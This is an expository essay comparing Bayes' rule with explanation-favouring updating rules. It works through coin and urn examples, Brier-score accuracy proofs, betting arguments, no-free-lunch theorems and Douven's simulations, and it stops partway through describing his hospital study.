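# Belief-updating rules and their environments: which rule works where, and whether success in simulation carries over

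## What is a belief-updating rule, and when does it suit its environment?

A belief-updating rule is a procedure for revising one's confidence in a set of hypotheses when new evidence arrives. The best known is Bayes' rule, and many philosophers hold that it is the only one a rational person may use. A rival school, which began in psychology, holds that the right rule depends on where a person uses it and what she wants from it. Much of the dispute depends on simple arithmetic, which the example of a coin can show.

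Suppose that a mint makes three kinds of coin, which land heads with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Someone picks up a coin and cannot tell by looking which kind it is. She has three hypotheses, and her degree of belief in each, as a number between 0 and 1, is her credence in it. Before any toss she has no reason to favour one kind over another, so she gives each a credence of 1/3. These starting credences are her priors. Each hypothesis also gives the evidence a probability, which statisticians call the likelihood. If the coin lands heads, the three likelihoods are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Bayes' rule makes each new credence proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For hypotheses H1 to Hn and evidence E:

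new credence in Hi = P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) ÷ [P(H1) × P(E | H1) + … + P(Hn) × P(E | Hn)]

The only purpose of the division is to make the new credences sum to 1. After a first head, the three products are 0.067, 0.167 and 0.267, which sum to 0.5, so the new credences are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. These become the priors for the second toss. If the second toss is also a head, the products are 0.027, 0.167 and 0.427, which sum to 0.62, so the credences become 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688.

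Bayes' rule is one of many functions that turn priors and evidence into new credences. A cautious person might work out the Bayesian answer at each toss and then move only halfway towards it. Under this half-step rule, the same two heads lead to credences of 0.158, 0.315 and 0.526. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, the philosopher Igor Douven (2019) studies rules that instead go beyond the Bayesian answer, by giving extra credence to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence.

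### Accuracy and speed

The most common measure of accuracy for comparing such rules is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of the squared difference between a person's credence in each hypothesis and that hypothesis's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A person who puts all her credence in the true hypothesis scores 0, and one who puts it all in a single false hypothesis scores 2.

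If the coin in the example is the 0.8 kind, then after two heads the Bayesian scores (1 − 0.688)² + 0.269² + 0.043², or about 0.17, and the half-step reasoner scores 0.35. If the coin is fair, the Bayesian scores 1.01 and the half-step reasoner 0.77. Both would have done better in that case by ignoring the tosses and staying at 1/3 apiece, which scores 0.67, even though neither made an arithmetic mistake. A fair coin gives two heads one time in four, so a single score reflects luck as well as the quality of the rule, which is why simulations average over many runs.

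People often want an answer soon as well as an accurate one. Douven measures speed of convergence by the number of tosses it takes for the credence in the true hypothesis to pass a threshold, which he sets at 0.9. He also counts how many tosses it takes to pass the threshold and stay above it, since a credence can rise past 0.9 and fall back. If the 0.8 coin lands heads every time, the reasoner from the example passes 0.9 at the fifth toss using Bayes' rule and at the tenth using the half-step rule.

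### What counts as the environment

An environment, here, is the process that determines which hypothesis is true and produces the evidence, together with the reasoner's limits and payoffs. To describe one, we have to specify how often each hypothesis is true, how the evidence is produced, how much time and computation the reasoner has, and how bad the consequences of her errors are.

Douven's main simulation includes all four. A doctor in an intensive care unit must diagnose a patient. The possible answers are the eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each is equally often the true one. One test result arrives per unit of time, independently of the others, and the true value is the probability that it is positive. The doctor has 100 units of time, during which the patient's risk of death climbs. She treats the patient as soon as her credence in one hypothesis passes 0.9. The right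 treatment lowers the risk and a wrong one raises it. Changing any of the four may change which rule serves her best. For instance, if the patient could safely wait, the slowness of a careful rule would do no harm.

A reasoner's environment can include her own limited capacity to compute. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who began this line of thought, allowed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that part of the environment may lie inside the reasoner's body, because a limit on what she can compute is as much a given of her problem as the facts outside her. The limit doesn't matter when she is comparing three hypotheses about a coin, but it does when she is reasoning about many linked variables. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019), by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, cites proofs that probabilistic inference in large networks of beliefs is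 NP-hard, even when an approximate answer would do. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that handles every such case in a reasonable time.

### From simple heuristics to updating rules

Simon objected that theories of rational choice asked too much of people by requiring them to list every possible outcome, rank them all and attach a probability to each. He proposed that people instead look for options that are good enough. In 1956 he suggested that the structure of an organism's environment lets it use simpler methods at little loss (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2021, *Studies in Ecological Rationality*). Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), take up his image of mind and environment as the two blades of a pair of scissors, whose cutting can't be explained by looking at only one blade.

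Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, Ralph Hertwig and their colleagues developed this idea into a research programme called ecological rationality. They hold that a method of reasoning is rational to the extent that it serves the reasoner's goal in the environment where she uses it.

The programme began with simple decision heuristics, which have little to do with credences. One example in Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, and may stop after the first answer. Another is the recognition heuristic, by which a person who has heard of only one of two options bets on that one. For the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, predictions based on the collective recognition of players by tennis novices were right 72% of the time, against 69% for predictions based on the Wimbledon experts'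 ratings. The heuristic is useless for judging the size of Chernobyl, because people have heard of the town for a reason unrelated to its size, and Todd and Gigerenzer report that few people rely on it in such a case.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, set out a procedure for finding out which strategy suits which environment. A researcher identifies the goal of the person or group, then the strategies open to them, then the structural properties of the environment, and finally determines the conditions under which one strategy is likely to reach the goal better than another. They contrast this with what they take to be the usual practice in psychology, where a researcher picks a rule from logic or probability theory, puts it in a story, and calls people irrational if their answers break the rule.

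The procedure can also be applied to updating rules, as Douven explicitly does. He fixes the doctor's goal of saving lives, gives her Bayes' rule and several explanatory rules to choose from, specifies the ward, and compares the rules by simulation. Results about heuristics do not automatically apply to updating rules, because a heuristic for picking the likelier winner yields only a choice, whereas an updating rule yields a whole set of credences, which the next piece of evidence will change again.

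### Three separate claims

Writers on ecological rationality often treat three claims as one: no rule is best everywhere, one can predict the best rule from the structure of the environment, and being rational consists in using a rule that fits the environment. These claims need different kinds of support, and one can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones.

That no rule is best everywhere is the easiest to illustrate. Return to the mint, and let the reasoner start, as before, with a credence of 1/3 in each kind of coin. What varies is the share of fair coins that the mint really turns out, with the two loaded kinds making up the rest in equal parts. Averaging over all the ways that two tosses can fall gives these Brier scores:

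| Share of fair coins | Bayes' rule | Half-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| One half | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Nine tenths | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Bayes' rule scores best until fair coins make up about 60% of the mint's output, and beyond that the half-step rule scores best. A defender of Bayes' rule can reasonably reply that the fault lies with the prior, not the rule. Someone who knew that nine coins in ten were fair would start from priors of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and using Bayes' rule she would then average a score of about 0.18, far better than anything in the table. The proofs in favour of Bayes' rule don't support the half-step rule either, because in them a rule is assessed by the reasoner's own credences. So whether "no rule is best everywhere" is true of updating depends a good deal on whether the prior counts as part of the rule, and on whether the reasoner could have known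 what share of the mint's coins were fair.

Even if no rule is best everywhere, advice to match rules to environments is useful only if we can tell in advance which rule will be best where. The programme's best evidence that we can comes from heuristics. Gigerenzer compares two methods of choosing between two options on the basis of several cues. One adds up all the cues by weight, and the other goes by the first cue that distinguishes the options and ignores the rest. If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, we can predict from this structure alone, without running a trial, that the two methods will always agree, because the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one. He also cites a survey by Özgür Şimşek of 51 real data sets; in half of them, at least 90% of the comparisons met this condition or one of two related ones.

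It is also a rather special case, and Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledged in 2007 that a deeper account of why certain environments fit certain heuristics was still missing. For many other cases, researchers map which strategies do well in which environments. Hertwig and colleagues describe a computer tournament in which Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran ten strategies against one another in 969 environments, varying the number of actions open to each player, how far the players' interests coincided, and how many of the payoffs the players could not see. This kind of mapping is informative about the range of environments it covers, but predicting what will work outside that range requires a theory.

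The claim that rationality consists in fit is philosophical, and no tournament could establish it. Someone could accept everything so far and still say that Bayes' rule defines the proper response to evidence, and that other rules are handy substitutes when time or information is short. Arkes and colleagues argue against the standard of coherence, which is conformity to the rules of logic and probability. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. A similar belief within the South African government delayed the use of antiretroviral drugs, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. This is a strong example against the view that coherence is sufficient for good belief, but few Bayesians hold that view, and the example leaves open whether coherence is necessary.

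Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on one kind of incoherence, in which people's preferences reverse depending on how an experimenter asks for them. Only four of these had tested whether the incoherence cost anyone anything. In those four, trading that exploited the reversals reduced either their number or their cost. In one experiment, the rate fell from 33% to below 5% by the ninth round. Arkes and colleagues read this as a sign that incoherence does little lasting harm, but it seems at least as natural to say that the participants found incoherence costly and gave it up. Gigerenzer himself warns against taking a lack of evidence for costs as evidence that there are none. He also accepts Bayes' rule where its assumptions hold, and recommends teaching doctors to present test results as simple counts of patients because it improves their Bayesian reasoning.

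### Test and deployment

People compare rules in a test environment, which is a simulation or benchmark, and then use the rule they choose in a deployment environment. A result transfers if it carries over from the first to the second. A score transfers if the rule does about as well in deployment as it did in the test. A ranking transfers if the rule that beat its rivals in the test also beats them in deployment.

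In the mint example, a rule's score can change while its ranking against the other rule stays the same. Suppose that a researcher tests both rules where a third of the coins are fair, and picks Bayes' rule with equal priors. If she then uses it where half of the coins are fair, its score worsens from 0.53 to 0.58, but it is still the better rule. Where nine tenths are fair, its score is worse still and the other rule does better. A rule can also keep its test score in a new environment while a rival better suited to that environment overtakes it. Whether the score or the ranking needs to carry over depends on the decision. A hospital that must use one of two rules needs only the ranking, but it needs the score if it is deciding whether to trust a rule with patients at all.

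Gigerenzer's own methodological principles partly address this problem. He insists on testing a method by how well it predicts data not used to fit it, and he complains that research on rationality has mostly not done this. Such a test catches a method that fits only the quirks of one sample. In the simplest case he analyses, however, the new sample is drawn at random from the same stable population as the old one, which he calls a minimal form of uncertainty. A researcher who moves from one mint to another is no longer sampling from the same population, so a good result on fresh coins from the first mint would not have shown her whether the method would work at the second.

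## If Bayes' rule is provably optimal, how can another rule do better?

At the mint where nine coins in ten were fair, a reasoner using Bayes' rule with equal priors did worse than one who changed their beliefs only half as much. Philosophers and mathematicians have several proofs that no updating rule is better than Bayes' rule, but every proof has conditions, and a rival rule can do better only where one of those conditions fails.

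A smaller example than the mint is enough to follow the proofs. An urn is either a black urn, which contains only black balls, or a mixed urn, which contains equal numbers of black and white ones. The reasoner gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and draws one ball. If it is white, the urn must be the mixed one. If it is black, Bayes' rule raises her credence in the black urn to 2/3, because the probability of drawing a black ball is 1 from the black urn and 1/2 from the mixed urn. But the black urn also explains a black ball better than the mixed urn does, and a reasoner impressed by this might raise her credence to 0.8. We can call this the bold rule. It agrees with Bayes' rule when the ball is white.

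### Bets and decisions

The oldest of the proofs, due to David Lewis and Paul Teller, concerns betting. Suppose that a bookmaker knows the bold reasoner's rule. Before the draw, the reasoner sells him a ticket for £20 that pays £30 if the urn is the black one. If the ball is white, the sale is void and she returns the £20. The price seems fair to her because her credence in the black urn, conditional on a black ball, is 2/3. She also stakes £3 to win £1 on the ball being black, which is fair because her credence in a black ball is 3/4. If the ball is white, she loses the £3. If it is black, she wins £1, but her credence in the black urn rises to 0.8, so she values the ticket at £24 and buys it back at that price. She loses £4 on the ticket and £3 overall. She therefore loses £3 whichever ball is drawn, although each bet seemed fair to her when she made it.

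The theorem behind this is that a reasoner is open to such a set of bets if and only if she departs from Bayes' rule. Douven notes that she can avoid the loss if she also follows a principle of looking ahead before she bets. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who has defended Bayes' rule against him, replies that looking ahead won't help someone who maximises expected utility. Once the ball turns out to be black, she expects the ticket to cost her £24, so buying it back for £23.99 seems a good deal even though she can see that it locks in a loss.

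Douven's main objection is that a foreseeable loss may be worth accepting. Eating in a restaurant costs more than cooking at home, but nobody thinks it irrational for that reason. A non-Bayesian rule might similarly bring gains that outweigh the losses. Pettigrew agrees that being open to a sure loss does not by itself make a rule irrational, since the bets that produce the loss are peculiar and a reasoner may never be offered them.

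He therefore relies on another argument, an expected-utility theorem that Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, credit to Peter Brown. It covers any decision the reasoner might make after the evidence arrives. Whatever she learns, Bayes' rule keeps her old credences in the possibilities that remain open and scales them up to sum to 1. Scaling doesn't change how acts rank, so the act that is best by her new credences is also best by her prior across those possibilities. No other credences could lead her to an act that is better by her prior. Suppose that, after a black ball is drawn, someone offers her a bet on the black urn in which she stakes £3 to win £1, which is worth taking only if that urn's probability is above 3/4. The Bayesian declines, but the bold reasoner accepts and loses 33p on average each time if the frequencies of the urns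 match the prior.

Pettigrew extends the theorem to a lifetime of decisions, assuming that the evidence a reasoner has at any time determines which decision she then faces. If he is right, the restaurant analogy fails, because the bold rule has no benefit when judged by the prior. It never leads to a choice with higher expected utility than Bayes' rule does, and sometimes leads to one with lower.

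### Expected accuracy

Many Bayesians think an argument about money misses the point, because a belief should first of all be accurate. Bayes' rule can be proved in a few lines to be the most accurate rule as measured by the Brier score.

Fix a piece of evidence E, and consider all the occasions on which it turns up. Let rᵢ be the share of those occasions on which hypothesis Hᵢ is true, and let qᵢ be the credence that some rule gives to Hᵢ after E. When Hᵢ is true, the credence in it adds (1 − qᵢ)² to the Brier score, and when it is false, qᵢ². Adding up over all the hypotheses, the rule's average score is

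Σ [rᵢ(1 − qᵢ)² + (1 − rᵢ)qᵢ²] = Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ)² + Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

The sum of rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) is the same for every rule. The sum of (qᵢ − rᵢ)² is zero if every credence qᵢ equals rᵢ, and positive otherwise, so the best credences are the shares rᵢ. If the frequency with which each hypothesis is true equals its prior probability, and the likelihoods are correct, then rᵢ is P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. This is the credence that Bayes' rule gives. The same holds for every other piece of evidence, so no rule has a lower expected Brier score than Bayes' rule.

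The formula also shows that departing from Bayes' rule worsens the average score by the squared distance between the two sets of credences. After a black ball, the Bayesian scores 0.444 on average. The bold reasoner's average is worse by 2 × (0.8 − 0.667)², or about 0.036, which brings it to 0.480.

In this version of the proof, the probabilities are frequencies in an environment. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, prove a result with the same structure in which the probabilities are the reasoner's own credences. (Conditionalization is the philosophers' name for updating by Bayes' rule.) Their result holds for every strictly proper measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if any probabilistic set of credences has a higher expected accuracy, calculated using those credences, than any other set. They also assume that the reasoner has a list of things she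 might learn and will learn exactly one of them. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, uses this assumption too but says that it is not really defensible. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt the starting point of these arguments, that accuracy is the only thing of value in a belief.

Greaves and Wallace's conclusion concerns only what the reasoner expects, so it needs no assumption about how often each hypothesis is true. Someone whose prior is badly wrong will still expect Bayes' rule to work best for her, but she may be mistaken.

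Douven objects that the reasoner calculates the expectation from her old credences, which the evidence is about to make her abandon. He asks why they should decide which new credences she adopts. Pettigrew and Briggs concede part of this. They say that the theorem, strictly, supports a plan made before the evidence arrives to update by Bayes' rule. To conclude that she should carry out the plan, we need a further premise, for example that it is irrational to drop a plan when nothing unforeseen has happened.

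In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew returns to an argument that he had made with Hannes Leitgeb and later given up. The reasoner calculates expected scores after learning E and leaves out every possibility that E excludes. After she draws a black ball, the old credences that remain are 1/2 for the black urn and 1/4 for the mixed one. If she weights the possible scores by these numbers, the best credence in the black urn is 2/3, the same value that Bayes' rule gives.

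This deals with the complaint that the old credences are out of date. Pettigrew has a different answer to the complaint that they may be wrong. He compares the reasoner to a person with a headache, who takes the painkiller that minimises her expected pain because she has no more direct way to minimise her actual pain. If the reasoner knows something that her prior leaves out, she should add it to the prior and then use Bayes' rule. That seems right as advice to someone who has only her own credences to go on. But an onlooker can't learn from it which rule will actually do best in the reasoner's environment, which is what ecological rationality is about.

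### Accuracy whatever happens

Pettigrew and Briggs try to defend Bayes' rule without relying on expected accuracy. They assess a prior and an updating plan as a pair, adding the inaccuracy of the prior to the inaccuracy of the credences the plan produces. They argue that if the plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other pair is more accurate however the world turns out.

The urn can turn out in three ways, and the bold reasoner's priors in them are 0.5 (black urn, black ball), 0.25 (mixed urn, black ball) and 0.25 (mixed urn, white ball). An alternative is to start from 0.545, 0.19 and 0.265 and use Bayes' rule, which gives the black urn 0.741 after a black ball. These are the two Brier scores, before and after the draw, added together:

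| | Black urn, black ball | Mixed urn, black ball | Mixed urn, white ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold reasoner | 0.455 | 2.155 | 0.875 |
| Alternative | 0.447 | 2.123 | 0.873 |

The alternative is better in every column, so even someone who rejects maximising expected utility has a reason to prefer it. But its priors imply that the mixed urn yields a black ball about 42% of the time, although half of the urn's balls are black. No Bayesian who is right about the contents of the mixed urn beats the bold reasoner in all three columns. The argument establishes that her prior and her rule do not fit together, but not which of them she should change.

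Nielsen found a mistake in the original theorem's further claim that nothing could beat a Bayesian pair in this way. Bayes' rule does not constrain what a reasoner does after learning evidence to which her prior gave zero credence. In his counterexample, a reasoner gives a possibility zero credence and plans to become certain of a different possibility if she learns that the first is true. Her plan complies with Bayes' rule, but a more sensible plan is never worse and sometimes better. Nielsen repairs the argument, and the flaw does not matter when every possible piece of evidence has some credence.

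### Where a rival rule can gain

Most obviously, another rule can do better when the Bayesian's prior is wrong. If the urn is the black one, the ball is always black, and the Bayesian with equal priors scores 0.22 while the bold reasoner scores 0.08. If it is the mixed one, the Bayesian scores 0.44 and the bold reasoner 0.64, averaged over the colour of the ball. The bold rule therefore has the lower average when more than about 58% of urns are black ones. When two thirds are, no rule can beat it, because Bayes' rule with the correct prior would also give 0.8.

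As in the mint example, a Bayesian who knew how common each kind was would have started with a better prior. Another rule has a real advantage over Bayes' rule only if that knowledge can shape the rule without shaping the prior. Evolution might produce such a rule, or a designer might choose one for people who will never learn the frequencies.

Another rule can also do better under misspecification, when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. Suppose nine tenths of the balls in the urn are black, but a Bayesian considers only the hypotheses that all of them are black and that half are. As soon as she draws a white ball, she becomes certain that half are black. She then predicts black with probability 1/2 on every draw, for an average squared error of 0.25. Someone who kept predicting black with certainty would have an error of 0.1. Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive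 Inference*, observes that when no hypothesis is true the aim must be to find the best one, in some sense of "best", and that the likelihood can then be the wrong measure of how far the evidence favours a hypothesis. He says the accuracy and betting arguments can't be adapted to another measure because they depend on the way the prior and the likelihood together form a single probability distribution.

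The proofs also leave out the difficulty of computation. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, cite a result that working out the likelihoods can be intractable even for someone who understands how the evidence is generated. A reasoner who cannot work out the Bayesian answer must use some other rule. If her prior and likelihoods would have been correct, then by the formula for the Brier score, the best rule she can compute is the one whose credences are closest, on average, to the Bayesian ones.

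The expected-utility theorem also assumes that the reasoner uses her credences well. Suppose that she wins £1 for naming the right urn and loses £1 for naming the wrong one, and that she names an urn only if her credence in it is at least 0.8. After a black ball, the Bayesian names no urn and gains nothing, while the bold reasoner names one and gains 33p on average. The Bayesian does worse here because the threshold is too high. At these stakes it pays to name an urn whenever one's credence in it is above 1/2, and a Bayesian who did so would gain the same 33p. Pettigrew makes this reply to a game of Douven's in which the players raise their hands when a credence passes 0.9. One can also ask whether 0.9 is the right threshold for Douven's doctor, who uses it to decide when to treat a patient. The reply is weaker if the reasoner can't choose the threshold. If a hospital's protocol sets it,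 a rule that compensates for it may be her best option.

### Almost any rule can be called Bayesian

The bold reasoner's behaviour can also be described as following Bayes' rule. Suppose she keeps her equal priors but believes that only a quarter of the balls in the mixed urn are black. The likelihood of drawing a black ball is then 1 for the black urn and 1/4 for the mixed urn, so Bayes' rule gives the black urn a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. After the draw, she behaves just as she did under the original description.

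Bayes' rule can reproduce the credences of any other rule, given a suitable joint prior over hypotheses and evidence. To construct this prior, we assign any positive probabilities to the possible pieces of evidence and multiply each by the credences the rule gives after that evidence. If the reasoner uses the rule repeatedly, her credence at each stage must be a weighted average of the credences she might have at the next. Dominiak and colleagues prove a similar "anything goes" result for messages such as "A is at least twice as likely as B". If a theorist may choose any joint prior over the facts and the messages, essentially every way of responding to messages counts as Bayesian.

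This does not make the dispute merely verbal in the urn case, because the reasoner knows what the mixed urn contains. Most Bayesians accept the Principal Principle, which says that if one knows the chance of an event, one's credence in it should equal that chance. Someone who knows that half the balls are black can't treat the proportion as a quarter just to make her rule look better. Pettigrew raises this objection to explanatory rules in general, and adds that switching priors without new evidence itself violates Bayes' rule and so exposes her to a sure loss.

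Calling a reaction un-Bayesian is a much weaker criticism when nobody knows the likelihoods. Dominiak and colleagues describe a doctor who reads that 80% of patients like the one she is treating improved, in a report whose origins she doesn't understand. To apply Bayes' rule, she would need to know how probable it was that she would receive exactly that report if the treatment works, and if it doesn't. She doesn't have a good estimate of either probability, and almost any reaction would be Bayesian under some assumption about them. It is more informative to ask which assumptions about the evidence would make her reaction Bayesian, and whether they are true in her environment.

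### No free lunch

If so much depends on the prior, a rule that needed none would help. A theorem David Wolpert published in 1996 seems to show that the search for one is hopeless, and that no way of learning from data is better than any other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these theorems with someone who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether her oatmeal will be tasty, using only the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods, including perverse ones such as expecting a change after every run of good breakfasts. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all histories have equal weight, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half. Wolpert's theorem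 extends this to classifying new cases from labelled examples, averaging uniformly over all possible environments, and he concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

The weak point is the uniform average. Giving every history the same weight assumes that the past carries no information about the future, because whatever the first two breakfasts were like, the third is tasty in exactly half of the remaining histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse the older criticism that this describes a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no learning method stands out there. Wolpert answers that anyone who favours an algorithm must show that the real distribution of environments suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has given no reason to start from a uniform distribution, or from any distribution over environments at all.

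The tie also depends on scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for other measures. It fails for credences under the Brier score. The share of tasty breakfasts is always one half, so the formula given earlier makes 1/2 the best credence every morning, and a person who learns from experience does worse than one who never learns. The person who never learns is a Bayesian who began with equal credence in all eight histories.

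Without the uniform average, a weaker claim still holds. For any method that takes in only data, there is an environment in which it does badly and some other method does well. Wolpert makes a similar point in his later account of his results, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). In his formula, an algorithm's performance depends on how well two lists of numbers match, one for the algorithm and one for the environment.

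Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker claim but deny that it counts against Bayes' rule, because the rule requires the user to supply a set of hypotheses, with priors and likelihoods, as well as data. One can reasonably ask only that such a method do as well as possible relative to what the user supplies, and the proof about the Brier score provides a guarantee of this kind. So if a simulation draws the true hypothesis from the prior, gives the reasoner the correct likelihoods, and ranks rules by their average Brier score, Bayes' rule must come first, apart from sampling noise. A rival can win only on some other measure or in a simulation that departs from one of these conditions.

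## Does favouring the best explanation beat Bayes' rule in simulations?

Douven's simulations meet two of the conditions under which Bayes' rule must do best: he draws the true hypothesis from the reasoner's own prior, and he gives her the correct likelihoods. But besides the Brier score, he measures how soon a reasoner becomes confident of the truth and how many patients a doctor saves. On these last two measures, rules that favour the best explanation often do better than Bayes' rule, and in his hospital simulation the users of Bayes' rule always died out. How much this counts against Bayes' rule depends on what else he required of the simulated doctors.

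### Three rules that reward explanation

The rule that Douven calls EXPL adds a fixed bonus to one hypothesis before rescaling the credences to sum to 1:

new credence in Hi = [P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) + bi] ÷ [the sum of P(Hj) × P(E | Hj) + bj over all hypotheses Hj]

Here bi equals c, the explanation bonus, if Hi is the best explanation of the evidence, and 0 otherwise. At c = 0 the rule is Bayes' rule. The formula doesn't define the best explanation. For coins, Douven adopts a proposal by Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher who first discussed the rule, in 1989, and argued against it. On this proposal, the best explanation is the hypothesis whose bias is closest to the frequency of heads so far. After 32 heads in 99 tosses, for example, the bonus goes to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 0.3. If two hypotheses are equally close, they share the bonus.

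EXPL adds the same bonus, c, to the best explanation however low its credence has fallen. If c is 0.05 and the latest toss had a probability of 1/2, one update raises that credence to at least 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9%, even from almost nothing. EXPL therefore quickly raises the credence of a hypothesis that the data have begun to favour, including a false one after a misleading run of tosses.

Two gentler rules use measures of how well a hypothesis explains the evidence, one from the statistician I. J. Good and the other from the philosopher Karl Popper. In both, the new credence in Hi is proportional to

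P(Hi) × P(E | Hi) × [1 + c × M(Hi, E)]

and the rules differ only in the measure M:

Good's rule: M = ln[P(E | Hi) ÷ P(E)]

Popper's rule: M = [P(E | Hi) − P(E)] ÷ [P(E | Hi) + P(E)]

Both measures are positive if the hypothesis made the evidence more likely than it otherwise was, and negative if it made it less likely. Every hypothesis therefore gains or loses a percentage of what Bayes' rule would have given it, and one with almost no credence can't jump to 9%. For the mint with three kinds of coin, these are the credences after a first head:

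| Rule | 0.2 coin | 0.5 coin | 0.8 coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| EXPL, c = 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.303 | 0.576 |
| Good's rule, c = 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.323 | 0.577 |
| Popper's rule, c = 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.328 | 0.555 |

A given value of c clearly means something different in each rule, so the bonuses can't be compared directly.

There is some evidence that people update in roughly this way. *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach, 2015) analyses an experiment in which 26 people watched ten draws from one of two urns whose contents they knew. After each draw they rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated the probability that the balls came from the first urn. The correct probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation in their estimates, and adding the ratings raised this to 90%. Scores calculated from Good's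 or Popper's measure also improved the predictions, though by less. It is unclear what the ratings measured, since people may call a hypothesis a good explanation because they find it plausible. In *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), participants were given two accounts of how a coloured ball might have been drawn, along with the correct prediction from each. A Bayesian would average the two predictions, giving more weight to the account that fitted the ball's colour better. Only 8% of the reported beliefs matched this average. A third followed the better-fitting account and ignored the other, which is what EXPL would produce with an enormous bonus, and another 18% gave the two accounts equal weight. People seem to favour what fits best, but neither experiment establishes that they follow one of the three formulas.

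### Speed in the coin study

Douven first compared EXPL with Bayes' rule on eleven kinds of coin, with probabilities of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each kind, he simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. Both reasoners started with a credence of 1/11 in each hypothesis and updated on the same tosses, one by Bayes' rule and the other by EXPL with c = 0.05. He compared how soon each reasoner's credence in the truth first passed 0.9, and how soon it passed 0.9 for good.

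EXPL was faster by both measures. Users of EXPL most often reached the threshold at around the hundredth toss, whatever the coin's bias, while users of Bayes' rule mostly reached it well after that. The difference was statistically significant for every bias tested except 0.1.

We can check the simplest case by hand. If a coin always lands heads, the Bayesian's credence that it must do so is, after n tosses,

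1 ÷ (0.1ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ + … + 0.9ⁿ + 1)

which is 0.893 after 21 tosses and 0.904 after 22. EXPL has to be worked out one toss at a time, because each bonus affects the next update. The credence is 0.895 after 11 tosses and 0.912 after 12. So the Bayesian passes the threshold at toss 22 and the user of EXPL at toss 12. Douven prints 23 and 14. One gets exactly those numbers by counting the starting credences as the first entry and by adding the bonus after the Bayesian credences have already been rescaled, so his program may differ slightly from his formula. EXPL is much faster on either count.

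The added speed brings a greater risk of error. Douven points out that after ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of exactly five heads is about 25%, so the whole bonus goes to a false hypothesis about three times in four. This risk falls with more tosses. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, it is about 17% at the hundredth toss and below 0.01% at the thousandth.

The average Brier scores reflect these errors. EXPL scored slightly worse than Bayes' rule for most biases, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Bayes' rule must still be more accurate on average over the biases, because the proof about the Brier score applies here. The differences were not significant because they were small compared with the chance variation in the tosses. Douven reports that in an earlier study of his, Good's and Popper's rules were faster but slightly less accurate than Bayes' rule, and slower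 but more accurate than EXPL.

Pettigrew doubts that speed measured this way is worth having. He imagines someone who keeps her credences unchanged for the first nine tosses, becomes certain at the tenth that the bias equals the frequency of heads so far, and never changes her credences again. If she is ever right, she is right from the tenth toss on, so she beats both Bayes' rule and EXPL when reasoners are compared by who is most likely to reach the truth first. But with a fair coin, she ends up permanently wrong three times in four.

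This is a good objection to judging rules by speed alone, but Douven doesn't do that. He warns against declaring EXPL the winner based on the coin study, because how much accuracy to give up for speed depends on what the credences are used for. He built the hospital simulation to create a situation where both speed and accuracy matter.

### The hospital study

The setting is the intensive care ward described earlier, where a doctor receives up to 100 positive or negative test results, one at a time, and treats as soon as her credence in one of the eleven possible values exceeds 0.9. Meanwhile the patient's risk of death climbs along a Weibull curve, which belongs to a family that statisticians often use for times to failure or death:

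risk of death by time t = 1 − exp[−(t ÷ l)ᵏ]

Douven draws the two constants at random for each patient, l between 50 and 250 and k between 0.5 and 5, so some patients deteriorate quickly and others hardly at all. If the risk is p when the doctor treats the patient, the right treatment lowers it to p ÷ a and a wrong one raises it to (1 + p) ÷ b. In his example, a and b are both 2, so a risk of 40% falls to 20% with the right treatment and rises to 70% with a wrong one. If the doctor never becomes confident enough to treat, the patient's final risk is the risk at time 100.

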